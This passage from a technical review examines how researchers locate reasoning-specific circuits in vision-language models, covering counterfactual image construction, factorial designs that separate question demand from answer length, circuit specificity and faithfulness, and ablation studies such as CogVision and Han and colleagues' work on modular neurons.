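The full method raised accuracy by an average of 8.36 points on the two counting benchmarks and 1.54 points on the other three. Fine-tuning alone accounts for a little over half of the counting gain and about two thirds of the gain on the other benchmarks. Most of the improvement in general ability therefore came from counting practice and did not depend on knowing which heads matter. SynReal has only 180 pictures, so its 11-point gain is about 20 more correct answers.

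The models learned more than the answers in the training set. After training on pictures with up to ten dots, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 35% to 48% accuracy on pictures with 11 to 20 dots.

As a control, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the colour or shape of a single object. This lowered average accuracy on the three general benchmarks by 0.3 points, which suggests that not all visual training helps. But the control used fewer pictures and adjusted different parts of the model. Each picture also contained only one object, so the control doesn't rule out that practice in attending to several objects would help even without counting. Che and colleagues used ablation to identify heads that counting shares with other tasks, and they attribute the transfer to those heads.

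### Changing one thing in a picture

The dot pictures also show how hard it is to change only one property. Every dot is the same size, so a picture with five dots has more black than a picture with three. A head that responds to the total black area would look like a counting head. Xu and colleagues controlled for this in their own dot task.

Photographs are harder to control, so some researchers corrupt the image with noise instead. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to all the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. The noise removes all the visual information at once, so a component can look important because it carries any part of the scene. The noise may also produce states that the model never encounters in normal use.

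Another risk is that replacing the picture with noise can reveal a route that the model can use but normally doesn't. In the noise experiment by Salazar and colleagues, restoring the states of the question tokens was enough for the model to name every drawn shape correctly. But when they patched the same tokens and left a real picture in place, the model answered from the image instead.

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOTICE, a method that replaces noise with "semantic image pairs". Each pair consists of two photographs whose labels differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model has to choose between two answers, one for each photograph. In the older VLMs BLIP and LLaVA-1.5, these pairs highlighted MLPs in the middle layers, while noise highlighted only the last ones. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider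 the middle-layer result more reliable, partly because earlier work on language models had also found those layers important. That agreement is encouraging, but the earlier work involved other models and tasks.

Two photographs whose labels differ in only one word still differ in many other ways. The goat may be larger than the puppy, in a different position and on different grass. In the pairs of happy and angry faces, the person may change too. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders tolerate minor changes in context. They also tried repainting part of a photograph with an image generator, which gave similar patching results but sometimes added artefacts such as extra fingers.

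The study also used only examples that BLIP answered correctly, 500 for each task. BLIP answered just 16.1% of the questions about subjects, verbs and objects correctly, although each question offered two options. Scoring required an exact match, including capital letters and verb forms, so many of the failures may have been due to wording. The examples used may not be typical of the rest.

In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) tried to edit only the relevant region of each image. For a question such as "Is the sofa red?", GPT-4o proposes an alternative colour, a segmentation model outlines the sofa, and an image editor repaints it. The researchers inspected the results and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or had changed something outside the region.

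They measured how much each method disturbs a picture by computing the cosine similarity between the image encoder's outputs before and after the change. A similarity of 1 means the two outputs point in the same direction.

| Change to the picture | Colour questions | Questions about actions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest noise | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Strongest noise | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Masking | 0.60 | 0.42 |
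| Redrawing the picture with an image generator | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Editing the region | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Region editing changed the encoder's output least, but high similarity alone does not make a good counterfactual. An unchanged picture would score 1, and weak noise scores nearly as high as the edits. The lower similarity for actions makes sense because changing "riding the horse" to "feeding the horse" means moving a person and filling in the background.

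Wang and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit and differently afterwards. This filter ensures that the edit affects the answer, but with yes-or-no questions it doesn't show why. A badly painted sofa could change "yes" to "no", just as a green one could. They also left out counting and questions with several steps, so the method is untested on the kind of reasoning the red-circle question requires.

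| Counterfactual | Main unwanted changes |
|---|---|
| Noise | Loss of all visual information; unusual internal states; use of backup routes |
| Two similar photographs | Background, size, position, lighting or the individual shown |
| Redrawing with an image generator | Artefacts and changes to other objects |
| Editing one region | Visible edges, spillover and poorly filled backgrounds |
| Mirroring a photograph | Every position reversed, and any writing too |
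| Generated shapes | Properties linked to the intended one, such as total area |

For the red-circle question, the exchange of red and blue that Xu and colleagues used is the cleanest of these options.

### Separating the number of judgments from answer length

Composite questions usually have short answers and captions are long, a problem that good counterfactual pictures do not solve. Researchers can separate the two differences with a two-by-two design that uses the same picture four times, varying how many judgments the question requires and how long the answer should be. The activations below are invented to show the arithmetic.

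| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| **One judgment** | "Which half contains the green triangle? Answer in one word." Mean activation: 0.2 | "Which half contains the green triangle? Describe it in about 50 words." Mean activation: 1.0 |
| **Several judgments** | "Which half has more red circles? Answer in one word." Mean activation: 0.5 | "Which half has more red circles? Describe them in about 50 words." Mean activation: 1.3 |

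Write m for the mean activation in each cell. The effect of requiring more judgments, called the demand effect here, is the same at both lengths:

- short answers: m(several, short) − m(one, short) = 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3
- long answers: m(several, long) − m(one, long) = 1.3 − 1.0 = +0.3

Asking for a longer answer adds 0.8 in both rows. A study that compares the short composite answer with the long description gets 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which is the demand effect of +0.3 minus the length effect of 0.8. The component would appear less active during reasoning, although it becomes more active whenever the question requires more judgments.

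The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the reasoning condition has a long answer and the comparison has a short one, the difference is 1.3 − 0.2 = +1.1, nearly four times the demand effect.

The four cells also show whether the two factors influence each other:

interaction = [m(several, long) − m(one, long)] − [m(several, short) − m(one, short)]

Here the interaction is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. If the last cell were 1.7 instead of 1.3, the demand effect would be +0.7 for long answers and +0.3 for short ones, so the interaction would be +0.4. The component's response to extra judgments would then depend on answer length, perhaps because the model counts the circles as it writes about them. The assumption of pure insertion would not hold for this component, and researchers would have to report the two effects separately.

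Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. In the original table, the composite question raises activation by 0.3 at both lengths, but that makes it 2.5 times as high for short answers and only 1.3 times as high for long ones. The interaction is clear in ratios but absent in differences, so researchers should choose the scale before they look at the results.

Interactions are also harder to measure than average effects. If all four cells have the same number of independent examples and the same variance, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average demand effect, so estimating the interaction as precisely takes four times as many examples.

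In the visual routes that Salazar and colleagues traced, the effect of answer format depended on the task. Listing the possible answers led the model to use the question's tokens when naming objects, but it relied on those tokens for spatial relations with or without the list. A researcher comparing the two tasks would therefore find a larger difference at the question's tokens without listed answers than with them.

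Crossing two factors does not remove other differences between the questions. In the example, the composite question also concerns five circles instead of one triangle. A simpler question about the same circles, such as whether they are all the same size, would be a closer control, though the model would still have to process all five.

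## Testing whether a circuit is specific to reasoning

Even with well-matched pictures, a circuit found for a hard question may include components that easy questions and captions also need. Suppose a small set of heads and neurons can answer the red-circle question on its own. One head might compare the two counts, while others recognise red or produce the word "left". To find out whether the set is specific to reasoning, researchers have to remove it and test the model on tasks that require little reasoning.

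### Faithful, complete, minimal and specific

Researchers commonly judge a circuit by three properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance, for a score near 1. The score can exceed 1 if some of the replaced components were working against the correct answer, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than a model with every component replaced.
- **Completeness:** the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. To test this, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model. The two scores should stay close.
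- **Minimality:** every component contributes. Removing it should change the score noticeably, at least once its backups are gone.

For example, two heads might both be able to pass on the number of red circles on the left, with the second acting only if the first fails. A circuit that contains only the first head is faithful but incomplete, because removing that head breaks the circuit, while the full model still works using the second head. If researchers add the second head to the circuit, it will seem unnecessary until they remove the first, so a test of minimality has to account for backups.

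A circuit can have all three properties without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured specificity in five text-only models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. Let D(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after removing the circuit for task B. Then

specificity gap for A = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other tasks B

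If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 40 points, and removing each of the other circuits lowers it by an average of 38, the gap is only 2 points. The addition circuit then matters for addition, but hardly more than the other circuits do on average.

Li and Subramani found circuits with two methods that estimate each component's effect. They also measured how much of each example's circuit consists of components that recur in at least half of the examples.

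| Units in the circuit | Specificity gap (points) | Recurring share of an example's circuit (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 0.7 and 5.4 | 88.6% and 78.4% |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 and 26.8 | 3.9% and 4.5% |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks changed little from one example to the next, but they were barely specific. Neuron circuits were specific but less stable across examples. The head-and-block circuits that the first method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task. In one model, SAE-feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits.

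### Removing each set and measuring both tasks

A stronger test uses two sets of components, one for reasoning and one for captioning, and measures both tasks after removing each set. If the sets are separate, the results should look like this:

| | Reasoning score | Captioning score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning components removed | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Captioning components removed | Stays about the same | Falls |

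This pattern is called a double dissociation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses it as the criterion for separate functions in recurrent networks. Other patterns support different conclusions:

| After removing the reasoning set | After removing the captioning set | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning falls | Only captioning falls | Each set does something that the other task can do without |
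| Only reasoning falls | Both fall | Reasoning uses captioning components and adds others, or reasoning is easier to disrupt |
| Both fall | Only captioning falls | The reasoning set includes components that captioning also needs |
| Both fall | Both fall | The tasks share components, or each removal damages the model in general |
| Neither falls | Neither falls | Backups took over, or the sets do not matter |

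The first row is stronger evidence than a fall in reasoning accuracy alone, because hard questions are easier to disrupt. Suppose some damage lowers the accuracy of each visual judgment from 99% to 90%. Accuracy on a question about one circle then falls to 90%, while accuracy on a question that requires five independent judgments falls from 95% to 59%, even though the damage affected only perception. If removing a different set of components harms captions but spares the hard question, difficulty cannot explain both results.

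The two tasks may share components even if they show a double dissociation, since subtraction would leave shared components out of both sets. Researchers can test for shared components by also removing those that matter most to both tasks.

They also need to check that the model can still write coherently. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) compares the effects of masking different parts of two older VLMs. Masking the important MLP neurons in the language model made the output meaningless. Masking parts of the vision encoder or the adapter made the output fit the picture less well, but its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is, remained stable. Either kind of damage can lower reasoning accuracy, so the table needs a column for fluency and one for easy perception questions in the same answer format. The deletions in Zhou's grid study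 changed 57% and 77% of the answers, but without these columns, the results can't show that the model's reasoning failed rather than its fluency or perception.

### CogVision and its eight functions

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for heads that specialise in different parts of visual reasoning. Their dataset, CogVision, contains 1,409 questions from existing benchmarks, split into 5,744 sub-questions. GPT-4.1 wrote the sub-questions and labelled each with one of eight functions, and three annotators checked the result. One question asks for the odds ratio in a medical study:

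| Sub-question | Answer | Function |
|---|---|---|
| What numbers does the table give? | 400 and 100 with exposure, 100 and 400 without | High-level visual reception |
| What is the formula? | (a × d) / (b × c) | Language knowledge recall |
| What is the result? | 16 | Mathematical reasoning |
| Which option matches? | B | Decision-making |

CogVision's other four functions are low-level visual reception, visual knowledge recall, language understanding and inference. None of them is captioning, so CogVision can separate reasoning from perception but not from captioning.

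Jiang and colleagues asked six VLMs the sub-questions, with the earlier sub-questions and answers in the prompt. For each answer, a language model chose the most important tokens, and the researchers averaged every head's output over them. They trained a probe on each head for each function, using only sub-questions that the VLM had answered correctly. Each probe had to distinguish examples of its function from an equal number of examples of the other functions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probes for fewer than 7% of heads reached 90% accuracy on any function.

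The probes read the answers, and the form of an answer often depends on the function. Mathematical answers tend to be numbers, decisions may be option letters, and low-level visual answers may be colours. A head that carries the letter "B" could therefore look like a decision-making head.

Jiang and colleagues address this concern in an appendix with histograms of text length and word clouds for the eight functions. The lengths overlap widely, and the researchers conclude that surface form does not differ systematically between functions. But overlapping lengths don't rule out differences in wording, and a classifier can combine many weak cues. Training a classifier on the words alone would be a better test. If it predicted the function nearly as well as the probes on the heads' outputs do, the probes would be poor evidence of specialised processing.

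### What accuracy near zero says about specificity

To test the heads' importance, Jiang and colleagues masked the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes for a function by scaling their output to nearly zero. They compared this with masking the same number of random heads. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B in percent, as judged by a language model.

| Function tested | Random heads masked | Selected heads masked |
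|---|---|---|
| Low-level visual reception | 71.0 | 12.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| Inference | 85.3 | 1.3 |
| Decision-making | 63.4 | 1.6 |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones in this model, but accuracy near zero is a reason to doubt that they are specific to reasoning. A model that had lost only the ability to decide would still choose the right option fairly often by chance. A score of 1.6% suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer.

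One published example fits this explanation. After the researchers masked the heads for language understanding, the model answered "Your answer here", apparently copying a placeholder from the prompt. In two more encouraging examples, masking produced the expected kind of error. A model with its mathematical heads masked listed three purple cylinders in fluent sentences but counted them as two. A model with its high-level visual heads masked overlooked a bowl of soup and recommended the sandwich next to it. A few examples don't show how common such errors are.

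The way heads were selected may also have made general damage more likely. Each probe received a head's output together with the average output of all heads in its layer. Because every head in a layer shares that average, it can raise all their scores and concentrate the selected heads in a few layers. Masking 10% of a model's heads is enough to mask every head in a tenth of its layers, whereas randomly chosen heads are spread throughout the network.

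An ablation study by Jiang and colleagues suggests that the layer average matters. They selected heads with and without it, and scored the 3B model's mathematical answers by text similarity. Masking the heads selected without the layer average left 85.4% of the answers unaffected, compared with 92.7% for random heads. With the layer average, 2.4% were unaffected, compared with 87.8% for random heads. The layer average may have helped to find the right heads, or it may have selected layers that the model needs for any answer. Random heads drawn from the same layers would be a better control.

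The result also depended on how the researchers removed the heads' output. When they replaced it with output from sub-questions about visual knowledge, 17.1% of the mathematical answers remained correct. When they replaced it with the average output for such sub-questions, 37.2% did. Some of the collapse in accuracy under masking therefore came from leaving the heads with almost no output.

Masking the mathematical heads in the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B affected its mathematics score about as much as masking random heads did. The text-similarity scores were 72.6% and 72.9%, respectively. Across all six models and eight functions, 11 of the 48 differences between selected and random heads were not statistically significant.

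On two other benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues masked the high-level visual heads for general questions and the mathematical heads for arithmetic about generated scenes. Accuracy fell by more than three points in only four of the 12 cases, although they describe a significant drop in all models. In two of those four, it fell from 94% to 0% and from 93% to 13%. Accuracy rose in three of the 12 cases.

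They came closest to showing a dissociation when they masked the heads for one function and tested another. They report that performance fell significantly more when they masked the heads for the function being tested. In a separate test of the 3B model, however, masking the heads for any of five simpler functions also hurt the more complex ones. Accuracy fell to between 17% and 50% on mathematical sub-questions that the model had originally answered correctly.

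Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which perception and recall support reasoning. That is plausible, particularly because they fed the model's own answers into later sub-questions, so an early mistake could cause later ones. But general damage to the model would produce the same pattern. Masking the mathematical heads and checking whether perception still works would help distinguish the two explanations.

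### Four tasks on the same pictures

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) directly compared captioning and question answering in *From Heads to Neurons*. They gave the model four tasks for each of 12,000 COCO photographs: answering a question, reading text, writing a one-sentence caption and judging whether a given caption fits. The tasks differed only in their instruction, apart from a blue box that marked the text to be read.

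Their method first finds the attention heads whose disruption most harms a task. It then ranks MLP neurons by how much less they push the output towards the correct answer when those heads are disrupted. Wang and colleagues kept the top 1% of neurons for each task and sorted them by whether they were on one task's list or several. Masking the neurons on a single list gave these relative drops in performance, in percent:

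| Neurons masked | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, captions | LLaVA-1.5-7B, questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important only for questions | 14.80 | 2.10 | 5.90 | 1.50 |
| Important only for captions | 2.35 | 7.35 | 0.50 | 6.20 |
| A random 1% of all neurons | 2.45 | 3.30 | 0.85 | 2.30 |

Both models show a double dissociation. The relevant comparison is within each column, because the tasks are scored differently. Masking one task's neurons also damages the other task no more than masking random neurons does.

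However, the questions are often simple, such as what kind of animal is in the picture, so the result separates captioning from question answering rather than from complex reasoning. It may also reflect the form of the output. In the individual cases Wang and colleagues examined, the caption-only neurons mainly promoted words such as "The", "A" and "main", while the question-only neurons promoted broad categories of answer. They conclude that neurons specific to one task mostly help with format and expression.

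Neurons on several tasks' lists often mattered more than those on only one. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking the neurons shared by question answering and caption matching lowered question-answering performance by 26.01%. Masking the neurons shared by question answering, text reading and captioning lowered captioning performance by 16.12% but question-answering performance by only 4.80%. Tasks that share neurons therefore don't necessarily depend on them equally.

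The sharing also depended on the writing in the photographs. When Wang and colleagues covered it, the effect of the three-task group on captioning fell from 16.12% to 7.68%, while the effect of neurons shared only by questions and captions rose from 6.10% to 13.25%. A set of neurons that seems to support captioning in general may partly consist of neurons for reading text in images.

### Neurons shared with text-only models

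If some components carry out reasoning in general, a VLM might use them for both pictures and text. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared VLMs with text-only models trained for mathematics or reasoning. They gave the VLMs geometry problems with figures and the text-only models word problems. They defined a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix, and counted it as important if removing it changed its layer's output by more than a threshold on every problem.

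Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B shared 74.5% of the neurons that were important in either model (4,703 of 6,312). This is far above the 18% overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found between text and image circuits, but Cui and colleagues' method does not subtract an easier-task baseline, so it also picks up neurons needed to process any text. The two Qwen models also have related language backbones, so much of the overlap may predate their specialised training.

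Removing the shared neurons had a drastic effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Benchmark | Unedited | Shared neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, with written reasoning | 48.8 | 0 | 36.4 |
| MME, perception and cognition | 1,681 | 0 | 1,510 |
| POPE, presence of objects | 86.2 | 0 | 75.9 |

Cui and colleagues call the neurons "both necessary and specific" to reasoning, but the results support only the first claim. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers.

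Their other experiment is better evidence that text and image reasoning share something. They moved the VLM's weights at the shared neurons towards those of the mathematical model. Accuracy on MathVista with written reasoning rose from 48.8% to 53.3%, while the POPE score barely changed. Transferring weights at an equal number of random neurons would show whether the choice of neurons mattered.

### How the circuit depends on the examples

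The examples used to find a circuit can hide differences within a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied this in text-only models. Their tasks included arithmetic and recalling which object was in which box. The circuit for each of these tasks explained the other task poorly, so they mixed the two datasets and searched for a single circuit. The table shows faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B.

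| Examples used to find the circuit | Arithmetic | Objects in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was as faithful as the separate circuits, but 98% of its connections were also in at least one of those circuits. It had combined two mechanisms, and measuring its faithfulness did not reveal this. A circuit found on all seven of Zhou's task types at once could likewise combine a mechanism for tile patterns with another for counting.

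Circuits can also differ between variants of the same task. Rai and colleagues changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter of their prompts and compared 136 pairs of variants. Each variant's circuit worked for the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked for the other variant, and in seven, neither did. In one model, a circuit found with questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

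One proposed method groups the examples by which connections matter for each one, then finds a circuit for every group. The grouping separated different tasks perfectly. Within a task, it did fairly well at separating the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

*Certified Circuits* addresses smaller changes to the dataset. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeatedly delete a random part of the examples and search for a circuit in what remains. They keep a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. If *p* is the probability of deleting each example, the kept components are guaranteed, with a chosen level of confidence, to survive any *r* additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

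r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, the formula gives 4.85, so the guarantee covers four changes. Deleting half of the examples in each run would give a value below 1, and therefore no guarantee.

In image classifiers, the method removed some misleading components. For the category "African crocodile", it kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped some that respond to birds. Anani and colleagues report that the resulting circuits had up to 56% higher accuracy than ordinary ones, including on unfamiliar kinds of images.

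A component can be stable without being specific to reasoning. If every reasoning prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", a component that responds to this instruction will appear in nearly every run. It would still appear after changing four examples, but might disappear if the answer format changed in every prompt.

Researchers can also trace one prompt at a time, as Yang, Xiong and colleagues did with Gemma-3-4B's answer about Mars. This avoids averaging over examples that the model handles differently, and it can suggest which intermediate concepts lead to a particular answer. But a single trace can't show what a task requires in general. In the text-only models that Li and Subramani studied, most of the neurons in one example's circuit appeared in fewer than half of the other examples' circuits.

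### Whether reasoning is separable at all

These tests assume that a VLM has parts for reasoning that researchers can separate from the rest. Jiang and colleagues argue that it does, because the heads with the highest probe accuracy are few and mostly differ between functions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, though the six models it studies are text-only. It uses 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of counterfactual pairs, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

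For each task, they found the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect and replaced those neurons' activations while the model worked on other tasks. The table shows the average drop in accuracy.

| Domain of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
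| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Han and colleagues also examined the models' output. Without the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. Without the neurons for physical reasoning, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The CogVision experiments lack this kind of fluency check.

The replacement activations came from the other prompt in each pair, which preserves most of what the model needs to produce any answer. But setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation gave similar results, so the choice of replacement doesn't explain the separation.

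The opposing view is that perception gives way to reasoning gradually across layers. The layer experiments by Li, Li and Zhou partly fit this view because vision and text-based mathematics depended mainly on different layers, but the division was not sharp. In CogVision, the heads linked to inference were more common in higher layers, while those linked to mathematics were spread throughout the network.

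The two views are compatible if they describe different levels of detail. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were concentrated in the same middle and late layers but hardly overlapped. A study that compares whole layers would miss that separation. Li and Subramani's results also suggest that the level of detail matters, since their circuits became specific only when built from neurons instead of heads and MLP blocks.

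The case for separate reasoning components is weaker for VLMs. Han and colleagues controlled for similarity in meaning, but their tasks differed in subject matter and none involved images. Captioning and complex questions can concern the same objects in the same picture, so they may share more components. A comparable experiment would use pairs of red-circle pictures to find neurons, remove those neurons, and check whether the model can still describe the circles and name their colour.
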